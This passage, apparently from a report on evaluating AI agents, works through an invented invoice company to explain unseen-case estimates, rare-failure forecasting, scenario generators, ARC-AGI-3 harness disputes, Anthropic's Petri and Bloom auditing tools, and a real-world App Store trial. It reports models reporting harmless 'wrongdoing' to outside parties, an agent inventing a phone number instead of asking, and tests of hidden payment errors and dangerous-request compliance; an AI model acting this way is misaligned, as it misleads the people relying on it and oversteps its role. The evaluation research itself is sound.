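E[N₁/n] = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the expected unseen share after n − 1 cases, because a new case is of kind k with probability pₖ, and none of the n − 1 earlier cases is of that kind with probability (1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹. One more case lowers the expected unseen share by at most 1/n, so N₁/n overestimates the unseen share after n cases by at most 1/n on average. With 500 cases, that is at most 0.2 percentage points.

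Suppose the 500 invoices fall into 140 kinds, 40 of which occur only once. About 8% of future invoices will be of a new kind. If the agent succeeds on 95% of invoices of known kinds and fails on every new kind, its overall success rate is 0.92 × 0.95, or about 87%. If it succeeds on every new kind, the rate is about 95%. Both are below the 98% the company claims. Even a perfect record on known kinds would guarantee only 92%, so to support its claim without evidence about new kinds, the company would need fewer than 2% of future invoices to be of new kinds.

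An evaluator doesn't need this range if the agent's developers have never used the sample. Suppose the agent gets 437 of the 460 invoices of repeated kinds right (95%), and 30 of the 40 one-off invoices. Its overall rate of 467 out of 500, or 93.4%, is a fair estimate for future invoices, including new kinds, because the sample had no other invoice of the same kind as each one-off. The range becomes useful if the developers study the 33 failures and fix them, because the agent may then handle all 140 kinds well but be no better at anything else.

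### How certain the 8% is

Chang and colleagues give an approximate 95% interval for the unseen share:

N₁/n ± 1.96 × √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n,

where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If 25 kinds occur twice, the interval is 8% ± 3.7 points, or 4.3% to 11.7%. At the upper end, the agent's guaranteed success rate falls from 87% to 84%.

A bound that holds for any distribution of kinds is much wider. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the same estimate to facts that appear only once in training data, states that with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no more than

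1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/δ)/n).

For 500 invoices and 95% confidence, this error is about 23 percentage points, so the unseen share could be as high as 31%. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 64,000 invoices, or 32 years' worth. The approximate interval is more useful in practice, but the wider bound shows how much that interval depends on its assumptions.

Very small unseen shares are especially hard to estimate accurately. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) constructs pairs of populations that can produce identical samples of any size, even though their unseen shares differ by a fixed ratio. If an evaluator estimates the unseen share at 0.1%, the true share could plausibly be 0.2%.

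### Deciding what counts as a kind

The estimate also depends on how the evaluator sorts the invoices, and sorting them too coarsely or too finely gives a number that doesn't help the finance manager. If the only kinds are "has a problem" and "has no problem", neither occurs just once, so the estimated unseen share is zero. If every combination of supplier, date and amount is its own kind, all 500 invoices may be one-offs, which would make the estimate 100%.

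A more useful rule is that two invoices are the same kind if the agent should take the same action on both for the same reason, and can find that reason in the same way. A disputed pump bill and a disputed printer bill are the same kind if the accounting system records both disputes. An invoice whose dispute appears only in old emails is a different kind, because the agent has to search for the dispute. The evaluator should write the rule down before counting and have two people sort some of the same invoices. If one person finds twice as many one-offs as the other, the evaluator should publish both estimates.

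The evaluator should count repeats with a single cause as one case. If a supplier sends the same faulty bill three times in a week, counting each bill separately would make a one-off look like a recurring kind of case.

A single example may also be too little to show that the agent can handle a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the estimate to cover situations with fewer than a chosen number of examples. By Turing's formula, kinds seen exactly once make up about 2N₂/n of future cases, which is 10% here. Requiring at least two examples of every kind therefore increases the evaluator's blind spot from 8% to 18%.

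### Species of program behaviour

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to software testing, where a "fuzzer" feeds a program millions of random inputs to try to make it crash. Each input is treated as a sampled organism, and the path it takes through the program's code is treated as its species.

In Böhme's main example, a fuzzer tested the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths that only one input had taken. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours there were 95 such paths in 124.8 million inputs, and the chance had fallen to about 8 in 10 million. A new crash would require a new path, so the chance that the next input reveals one is no higher than these figures.

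Böhme also estimated the total number of paths by adding roughly N₁²/(2N₂) to the number already found, but this estimate was less stable. The figures after 12 hours imply a total of about 6,400 paths, but after a week the estimate was 5,408. For the invoices, the same formula suggests about 32 missing kinds. The estimate that 8% of invoices are of a new kind is more reliable and more useful.

The fuzzer in this example concentrates on inputs similar to those that led to new paths, so its sample isn't truly random. In one test, the formula for extrapolating coverage predicted that it would reach 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. An evaluator who looks for more examples of whatever made the agent fail creates a similar bias and should leave those extra cases out of the estimate.

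A fuzzer's estimate also describes the fuzzer's inputs rather than what people do with the program. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the formula to reports from test users instead, so that each defect counts according to how many users meet it. The result is an upper bound only on average, although they call it an upper bound. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true share 7.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true share in only 57% of samples. A company deciding whether to release an agent should use the upper end of an interval instead.

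### When nothing has gone wrong

After repairs, the agent might handle 150 fresh, randomly chosen invoices without an error. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the limit is about 3/n, the same as for error-free days. For 150 invoices this is 2%, just enough to support the company's claim of 98%.

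Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. If the sample contains one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the evaluator needs 237 invoices to support the same claim.

The rule covers new kinds of invoice as well as known ones, but only if the runs are a random sample of future work. Repeating one invoice 150 times provides evidence about that invoice alone. A few repeats provide little evidence even about that invoice, since five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studied prompts on which a model had not failed in five tries, and used their content and relation to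 other prompts to predict which were most likely to fail with more tries. Retesting the riskiest 10% uncovered 25.4% of one model's hidden failures and 18.7% of another's, compared with the 10% expected from a random choice.

A grader must also notice a failure when it occurs. If a misbehaviour never appeared in about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 0.0004% on its rate. Williams and colleagues used a higher threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehaviour, partly because they assumed only that their audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times. A failure as rare as one in 10 million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing at all in a sample of a million.

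### Forecasting failures that the test never produced

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from near misses. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a small chance of complying. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measure this chance, p, for each test request and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls almost linearly as the score rises, once the score is high enough. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

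In the invoice example, suppose the riskiest of 100 forged bills has a 0.01% chance of fooling the agent, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance, so −ln p halves from 9.2 to 4.6. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of 10,000 bills has a 10% chance and the riskiest of 100,000 has a 32% chance. A test of 1,000 bills, each tried once, might well show no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests, with four models and samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, 72% of forecasts were that accurate. The average error in those tests was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low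 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The method would take more computation for an agent. The researchers could often calculate the chance of a particular sentence directly from the model's output probabilities, but an agent makes a payment only after many steps, so an evaluator would have to run each case thousands of times to measure a chance of 0.01%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures small chances for single replies with less computation. It alters the model to misbehave more often, collects the bad replies, and reduces the weight of each one by how much less likely the original model is to produce it than the altered model. The paper does not show that this works for long runs with tools.

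### When the past is a poor guide

All these calculations assume that future cases resemble past ones. Usage changes for ordinary reasons, such as a new product or the end of the tax year. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates during each release may explain some of this. They suggest sampling from the most recent traffic. A small company may have too few invoices from the last month, so the evaluator could use a full year of invoices and check whether the latest months differ.

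Adversaries are harder to account for because they respond to what the agent does. Jones and colleagues tested only requests that didn't adapt to the model's answers. If a fraudster discovers that the agent pays old bills under new numbers, such bills may soon rise from one invoice in 2,000 to one in 50, an increase that no sample taken before the discovery could reveal.

A more capable agent also attracts new kinds of work. Once it can read scanned bills in Polish, colleagues will start forwarding them, but last year's mailbox contains none because nobody would have tried. The limits in the agent's operating domain reduce this problem if software enforces them.

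Finally, the unseen share is a proportion of cases, so it can be small even when the missed cases account for most of the expected loss. Suppose one invoice in 2,000 is a forgery that the agent would pay, at a loss of €40,000. Suppose the agent also makes ordinary mistakes on 5% of invoices, at €60 each. Averaged over all invoices, forgeries cost €20 per invoice and ordinary mistakes cost €3. Forgeries therefore account for 87% of the expected loss, but a sample of 500 invoices has a 78% chance of containing none.

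An evaluator can sample known risks more heavily and correct for this when estimating the overall error rate. If one invoice in 500 has unconfirmed bank details, five years of records with 10,000 invoices contain about 20 such cases, and the evaluator can test the agent on all of them. If the agent pays 2 of them, it will make this mistake on about 0.02% of all invoices, or once every two and a half years. But with only 20 cases, the true rate could be several times higher.

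### Updating the estimate after release

Once the agent is at work, every randomly chosen invoice that a person reviews adds to the sample. Of the first 100, about 8 should be of new kinds. Suppose 8 are, each of a different kind, and 9 of the 40 kinds previously seen once appear again. There are now 39 kinds seen once in 600 invoices, so the estimated unseen share falls to 6.5%. If 20 of the 100 had been of new kinds, a change in the mailbox would be the more likely explanation, and the company should rely more on the new invoices than the old ones.

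The company can keep this estimate when it replaces the underlying model, because the kinds of invoice depend more on suppliers and colleagues than on the agent. But the count of error-free runs restarts from zero.

Williams and colleagues compare each forecast with the real rate after release, which shows how far to trust the next forecast. For example, if a company replays old invoices and forecasts one wrong payment in 1,000, but audits find five, it should look for a difference between the replay and the real system before the next update. Jones and colleagues also suggest monitoring near misses by tracking the highest chance of failure among recent requests. If that value rises, the company may be able to spot a problem before anything goes wrong.

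The reviews have to include payments that nobody has questioned, because suppliers hardly ever complain about being paid twice.

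## Generating situations that nobody listed

Turing's formula can estimate how many of the invented company's future invoices will be of a new kind, but it can't produce one. To produce such invoices, the evaluator needs a generator, a procedure that creates situations its author did not write individually. Dealing cards is a familiar example, since the deck's maker did not plan any of the hands.

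### Every world a computer could run

Legg and Hutter described the most ambitious generator in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), where they used it to define machine intelligence. An environment, in their sense, is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could run. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Every environment has some weight, but simpler ones have more. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

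Nobody can calculate this score exactly. Showing that a 500-bit program is the shortest for its environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can determine which. A search may keep finding shorter programs without ever establishing that the latest one is the shortest.

K also depends on the programming language, which the theory calls the reference machine. A program in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so the two values of K differ by at most the interpreter's length. That difference is small for programs of a million bits, but 30 extra bits change a weight by a factor of about a billion. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that for any agent a computer can run, even one that always does the same thing, some choice of language gives a score close to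 the maximum.

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a practical version in 2010, called an anytime test. They replaced K with a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This measure can be computed, because very slow programs no longer need to be ruled out. They also kept only environments in which an agent acting at random scores zero on average, and in which one early mistake can't spoil everything that follows. The test begins with a very simple environment and little time. If the agent does well, the next environment is more complex and allows more time. If it does badly, the next is simpler. The examiner can stop at any moment, and the estimate improves the longer the test runs.

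Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoided having to compute Kolmogorov complexity (K) by sampling programs instead of environments. If a coin flip decides each bit, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. A given short program is therefore more likely to come up than a given longer one, and nobody needs to find the shortest program for each environment.

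*Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) describes an early trial of a simplified anytime test. Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error, did about as well as people. The generated worlds probably gave people little chance to use the abilities that make them more intelligent than Q-learning.

Every generator is built on a view of which worlds are likely. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simpler worlds more weight, which they justify by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of judging an agent by its decisions across many environments but rejects this reason for the weights. The objection is a good one for an evaluator. A world in which every bill is honest takes less code than one with a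 patient fraudster, so the formula gives it more weight, but whether fraudsters write to the invoice company depends on how much money the company has.

### Changing a familiar world without warning

DARPA, the US military's research agency, chose a more modest generator for its 2019 programme SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), one that changes something in a world the agent knows. Ted Senator, who managed the programme, gave Verdict the example of a chess game in which the board grows halfway through, or rooks start to move like bishops. DARPA (2019) asked for software that generates changes at distinct levels of a hierarchy, and for agents that can respond to them.

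The hierarchy has eight classes. The examples below apply them to the invented company.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Objects | A credit note, when the agent has only ever seen invoices |
| Agents | A debt collector writes on a supplier's behalf |
| Actions | A supplier starts taking money by direct debit |
| Relations | Two suppliers now share one bank account |
| Interactions | Paying one supplier late makes another stop delivering |
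| Environment | The bank moves its deadline from evening to noon |
| Goals | A supplier wants to lose the contract and bills accordingly |
| Events | A flood closes the warehouse, so nobody confirms deliveries |

The classes describe what a change affects, and a change further down isn't necessarily harder to handle. For example, an agent may notice the flood at once but overlook the shared bank account.

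The groups that built the agents did not write the changes. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues, who built the OpenMIND agent, credit teams at the University of Texas at Dallas, the Australian National University, Washington State University and the US Naval Research Laboratory with making objective evaluations possible. The test worlds included a version of Minecraft, a clone of Angry Birds and a cart that balances a pole. Agent builders learned what had changed only after the evaluation, so they could not prepare for a particular change.

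In a typical trial, the agent played a series of normal games, then a change began without warning and lasted for the rest of the trial. A trial counted as a correct detection only if the agent noticed the change and had raised no false alarm beforehand. Suppose the invoice agent goes through 20 such trials and notices the change in 15. In 3 of those 15, it had already raised a false alarm, so its detection rate is 12/20, or 60%. The evaluators also compared the agent's performance after the change with a standard agent's performance before it. In some trials they told the agent that something had changed, which helped separate failing to notice from failing to adapt.

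*Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that balanced a pole using an explicit model of the physics. The agent compared each movement with the model's prediction, and when the two differed, it searched for a change to the model, such as stronger gravity or a longer pole, that would explain the difference. It recovered quickly, and a person could see from the repaired model what change the agent had inferred. But the search could adjust only quantities that its designers had put in the model, so the agent could detect many more problems than it could repair.

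SAIL-ON's secrecy is easy to copy. The invoice company's evaluator could ask a colleague to change one thing in the test world each month without telling the agent's developers, or even the evaluator, what changed.

### Games without instructions

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to submit an action.

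Human designers wrote the situations in each game one by one, so they are new only to the player. To keep them new, the designers used no numbers, letters or cultural conventions, such as green for "go", according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Only 25 of the games are public, and the 110 private ones are harder and deliberately different. To check that two games were distinct, the designers tried to write one program that solved both. If that program could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Legg and Hutter also used program length, but to weight worlds rather than to distinguish them.

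Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two completed every level without having seen the game before. The 414 candidate games drew 2,893 attempts from 486 people. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle counts if there are two. If a model takes a actions, it scores (h/a)² on the level, with a cap on how much it can gain by beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

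At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%, against 100% for people. The forum user momom2 called this comparison basically p-hacking, since people score 100% by definition and squaring penalizes anyone slower. The criticism is partly fair. If only one person in ten can solve a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers solve it is still about 26% (1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹), so some games that most people fail could pass the filter. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. But the squaring doesn't explain the low scores at launch, because the models made almost no progress in the games. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the typical human number of actions, so any finished level earned at least about 4%. A model that barely finished the first of five levels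 in every game would have scored 4% × 1/15, or about 0.3%.

### The same model at 63% and 99.9%

Six months later the scores looked completely different, but how different depends on how the harness manages the model's memory.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found two problems with the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work the game out again every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted the point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6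 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built with knowledge of the benchmark but allowing general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them.

The foundation was strict because a harness built after studying some of the games contains some of its designers' own insight into them. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. On a variant of a different game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on yet another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

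The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways when it came out in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice, and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's memory settings (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The table shows the best scores on the private games for this and some other models, including those that Faisal (2026) reported in December in *ARC Prize 2026*.

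| Model | Standard harness | Provider's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and mentioned the different harness in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. TNW is right about how to compare the models. But the 99.9% figure is the better guide to what Astra can do, because customers can use the same settings. A bookkeeper who forgot every evening why she had held the pump bill would also do badly, even if her judgement were good. The invoice company should test its agent with the memory it will have at work.

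With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many, so it didn't win by trying everything. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a shorthand it had made up for the game. In a third set-up, where it could write code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat when guards appeared, and then modelled their patrols.

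### What an unfamiliar game leaves out

These results are strong evidence that a current agent can work out unexplained rules by experiment, which was in serious doubt as recently as March. They are weaker evidence about how agents handle unfamiliar contexts in general, partly because of how the games work. ARC Prize itself notes that the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and that they lack the complexity of the real world. The grid also doesn't change while the player thinks. Most importantly, pressing a key to find out what it does carries almost no risk, whereas an agent that pays a doubtful invoice to find out whether the supplier is honest could lose the money.

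The games also exclude most of what the report's invented bookkeeper knows, such as what a polite request for early payment means. This makes them fair to people from anywhere, but a perfect score isn't evidence that a system understands customs, law or other people's wishes. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive but expected plenty of trouble on open-ended real tasks.

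It is also unclear how much of the difficulty at launch came from having to discover the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games in short strings of text. In the text versions, people no longer had the efficiency advantage they had in the originals. This is weak evidence, because there were only five games and the copies were imperfect, but it suggests that the early models struggled partly with visual perception and spatial reasoning.

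Practice could account for some of the later gains. A developer can have a model invent thousands of similar games, solve them, and train on the solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. When tested on the second version, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours although nobody had told it what the code was. The private games guard against memorised answers but not against long practice at this type of puzzle, so a new generator gives the best evidence when developers first encounter it.

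### Letting a model invent the scene

A language model can write situations that include the customs and people the games leave out. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool in which one model audits another. The researcher writes a short seed instruction, which for the invoice agent might be "find out whether it hides a payment error from the auditor". The auditing model plans a scene, writes instructions for the model being tested, and simulates the user and the tools. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. Afterwards a third model, the judge, reads the record and scores it for deception and dozens of other traits.

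Anthropic's first trial used 111 seed instructions on 14 models. In some scenes, an agent found out about wrongdoing at a fictional company and could report it. A few models reported the company even when the "wrongdoing" was plainly harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have reacted more to the story's familiar pattern than to its facts. An evaluator who saw only the original scenes might have taken the reports as a sign of strong principles.

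Bloom, which Anthropic released that December, starts from a description of one behaviour and measures how often it occurs. A model processes the description and any examples, then generates scenarios. It runs each one with the target, and a judge rates it from 1 to 10. Anthropic usually reports the share of scenarios that score 7 or more.

A few tests have measured how accurate these tools are. An earlier Anthropic auditing agent, which explored widely as Petri does, found 7 of 10 quirks that researchers had planted in models. Bloom distinguished nine of ten models instructed to behave oddly from an ordinary model. The tenth model's quirk was self-promotion, and inspection showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. Anthropic also had people score 40 conversations by hand. Of the models tested as judges, Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation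 of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

With 40 conversations, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. A high correlation shows only that the judge puts conversations in nearly the right order. A judge that scored everything two points too high would have the same correlation but would push many harmless conversations over the threshold of 7. Bloom also received a description of each quirk, which an evaluator worried about unforeseen behavior can't provide. These models all date from 2025, and today's are probably better judges, but each new judge needs the same check against people.

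### A hundred scenes or one scene a hundred times

A tool that writes a thousand scenarios may produce many that are alike. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. The models came from different companies, so using a second company's model as the auditor may add less variety than one would hope. Bloom lets the user choose between many separate scenarios and variations on a few, but even the separate ones start from the same description and the same model's ideas.

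An evaluator can measure the repetition. If two randomly chosen scenarios are of the same kind with probability q, the set is about as varied as one with 1/q equally common kinds. Suppose Bloom generates 200 scenarios about the invoice agent, and the evaluator compares 100 random pairs. If 5 pairs are the same story with different names, q is about 5%, and the 200 scenarios offer roughly as much variety as 20 distinct ones. The estimate is rough because it rests on five matches, but 20 is much closer to the truth than 200. To decide whether two scenarios are of the same kind, the evaluator can use the same rule that sorts invoices into kinds.

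Low variety matters less when the scenes are close to real work. A hundred variations on a late-payment dispute may reveal that the agent gives in when a supplier is rude, which one scene could not. Reporting the result as if it covered a hundred different problems would be misleading. Scenes by the same author may also share a style that the target learns to recognise, which brings back the problem of frame awareness.

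### A generator for the invoice company

The evaluator could build a simple generator without a language model. The generator starts from an ordinary purchase, in which the company orders something, receives it, gets an invoice and pays. It can change seven things: the order, the delivery, the invoice, the payment, the supplier's record, the approval and the messages. It can change them with six operations: copy, split, delay, cancel, alter and contradict. The generator picks one thing and one operation, applies the change, and then has a 50% chance of adding another.

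There are 7 × 6 = 42 possible changes, though a few make no sense and the program has to discard them. Ignoring those, half of all scenarios have one change, a quarter have two, and a quarter have three or more. A particular series of n changes has a probability of 1/84ⁿ, so a given series of three comes up about once in 590,000 scenarios. Long descriptions are rare but always possible, as with Legg and Hutter's weights. Each change can act on the result of the previous one, whereas pairwise coverage chooses among fixed values.

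For example, the company orders 20 valves at €300 each and receives a bill for €6,000. The program splits the delivery so that only 12 valves arrive, then cancels the order for the other 8. Then it copies the invoice, so the same bill arrives again under a new number. The agent now has two bills totaling €12,000, but the company owes only €3,600. Nobody wrote this case, and it is a rather good one because a check for duplicates would catch the second bill but still let the agent pay the first in full.

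The program can usually work out the answer because it records what really happened separately from what the agent can see. The company owes the price of what it ordered, received and kept, less what it has already paid. But before the run, the finance manager should settle questions such as whether the agent should send €3,600 at once or ask for a corrected bill first.

Flipping the coin also assumes that both outcomes are equally likely, which is probably wrong. The evaluator can replace it with frequencies from the company's records, so that split deliveries are common and cancelled approvals are rare. Even then, the generator is better used to find failures than to estimate how often they will happen, which is what the random sample is for.

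Choosing at random from listed options will never produce the following case. A cleaning firm bills a company €900 every month. The order, the confirmation of the work and the approval all match, and the bank details have never changed. But the firm belongs to the company's finance manager and has never done any cleaning. The agent can find evidence of this in the door log, which shows that the cleaner's swipe card has not opened the front door since the contract began.

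The generator can alter an approval, but it treats the manager's final approval as the correct record of what the company owes. If someone added the cleaning firm by hand, the answer key would mark the payment as correct, and an agent that took the matter to the managing director would fail. A language model would probably produce the case of the corrupt manager within minutes, because such characters are common in crime novels, but it might take much longer to produce the case of twelve valves and two bills for twenty.

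## Testing agents in the real world

A trial inside a real company contains context that no table of factors or generator would supply. If the invented company were real and its finance manager owned a sham cleaning firm, the firm's bill would arrive every month whether or not an evaluator had thought of it. The door log and old emails would already exist, and real suppliers would get angry about things no author would have chosen.

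An agent tested in a real setting gets this context from the setting, but the evaluator has no answer key. The evaluator spends less time building a test environment and more time finding out what happened.

### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for a long, messy task that researchers run once or a few times and judge mainly by reading the agent's logs. They classify evaluations along five dimensions:

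- Openness. The agent deals with live users, services or platforms, not with a sandbox.
- Complexity and duration. The task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
- Number of tasks. There is one task, or so few that someone can inspect each of them closely.
- Human intervention. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out software.
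- Method of evaluation. The findings come mainly from the logs, not from an average score over many runs.

No single dimension determines whether a project counts as a real-world test. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler (a program that translates C source code into machine code) that could compile the Linux kernel. The agents worked in a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues still count the project because it was one long task with human help and a qualitative assessment. Anthropic's search for security holes in the Firefox browser took place in a real setting, but its main purpose was to fix the browser. Kapoor and colleagues count such work only if somebody documents the agent's role systematically and publicly.

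The number of runs is small partly because runs are expensive. Carlini's compiler cost about $20,000, so a hundred repetitions would have cost $2 million. Kapoor and colleagues also need fewer runs because they mostly want to know the best an agent can do with enough money and some help, not how it does on average. Abilities that are expensive and fragile today may soon be common, and the researchers want to give companies and governments time to prepare. The invoice company wants to know what its agent will do on an ordinary day, so it has to adapt the method.

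### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such evaluations regularly. In the first one, an agent had to build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They asked for a simple app because they were less interested in the programming than in the other work needed to publish it. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, put a privacy policy on a public web page, answer compliance questionnaires and pass a review by people it didn't control.

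The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a harness that can operate a browser and run for days. It had a virtual Mac with broad permissions and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Apple's rules require a person to set up the developer account and to start the public release, and the agent was responsible for everything else. The main criterion was whether the app was released. The researchers also counted how often a person had to intervene, and separated unavoidable interventions from those that reflected a weakness in the agent. They logged every action, screenshot and piece of written reasoning, and checked each day that the agent hadn't stalled.

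The researchers first did two dry runs, stopping just before submission to avoid adding to Apple's review queue. They then fixed several faults in the set-up that these runs had revealed. Preparing the environment took about eight hours of work and $50 in model fees.

In the main run, the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later.

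People intervened five times. Three interventions were needed because of Apple's rules, which among other things block software from clicking through the two-factor login. A fourth was needed because OpenClaw crashed. Only the fifth was the agent's fault, because it could no longer find the login details the researchers had given it. After asking for help, it found an access key where it should have looked first, and carried on. Kapoor and colleagues call this a failure of memory management rather than capability, since the agent knew how to log in. That distinction would give a company little reassurance, because keeping track of things over ten days is a large part of the job. An invoice agent that forgot which bills it had paid would do more harm than one that couldn't use the payment form.

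The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number required by Apple's form, which the main criterion would have missed. It chose a number reserved for use in fiction, although it knew it could ask for help because it had done so for the login details. Nobody noticed until later, and Apple approved the app anyway. Apple also approved a sound switch that did nothing and a screenshot with visible formatting errors, so a real-world review may be no stricter than a scripted test.

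The whole run cost about $1,000. Development and submission cost $25, and the agent spent the other $975 checking whether Apple had decided yet. The checks initially cost $35 an hour, which would have come to $8,400 over ten days. Partway through, the agent, unprompted, handed the checks to subagents and kept shorter daily notes, which reduced the rate to $3 an hour. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would not have seen that the agent wasted money on the checks or that it found a way to reduce their cost.

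Apple's reviewers raised no serious objections, so the test doesn't show how the agent would have responded to a rejection. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because someone could now use agents to submit apps in bulk.

### Telling the agent about the test

Kapoor and colleagues told the agent that it was being evaluated. They expected capable models to guess this anyway, and future agents may well come across descriptions of CRUX while doing other work. They also argued that an agent's awareness of being tested is mainly a problem for tests of how it chooses to behave. An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, even if it knew it was being tested.

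They also explained the scoring. Avoidable requests for human help would count against the agent, but handing over tasks such as CAPTCHAs would not. Without this explanation, the agent might have avoided asking for help even when it should have.

Their argument works for the published app but not for the phone number, which is evidence about what the agent chooses to do when a form needs a fact it doesn't have. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent the number, since asking for help might have lowered its score. An evaluator who announces a penalty for questions should expect fewer questions, including fewer good ones. The finance manager would do better to tell the invoice agent how he will treat its questions at work, and then treat them the same way during the trial.

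### A shop and a village

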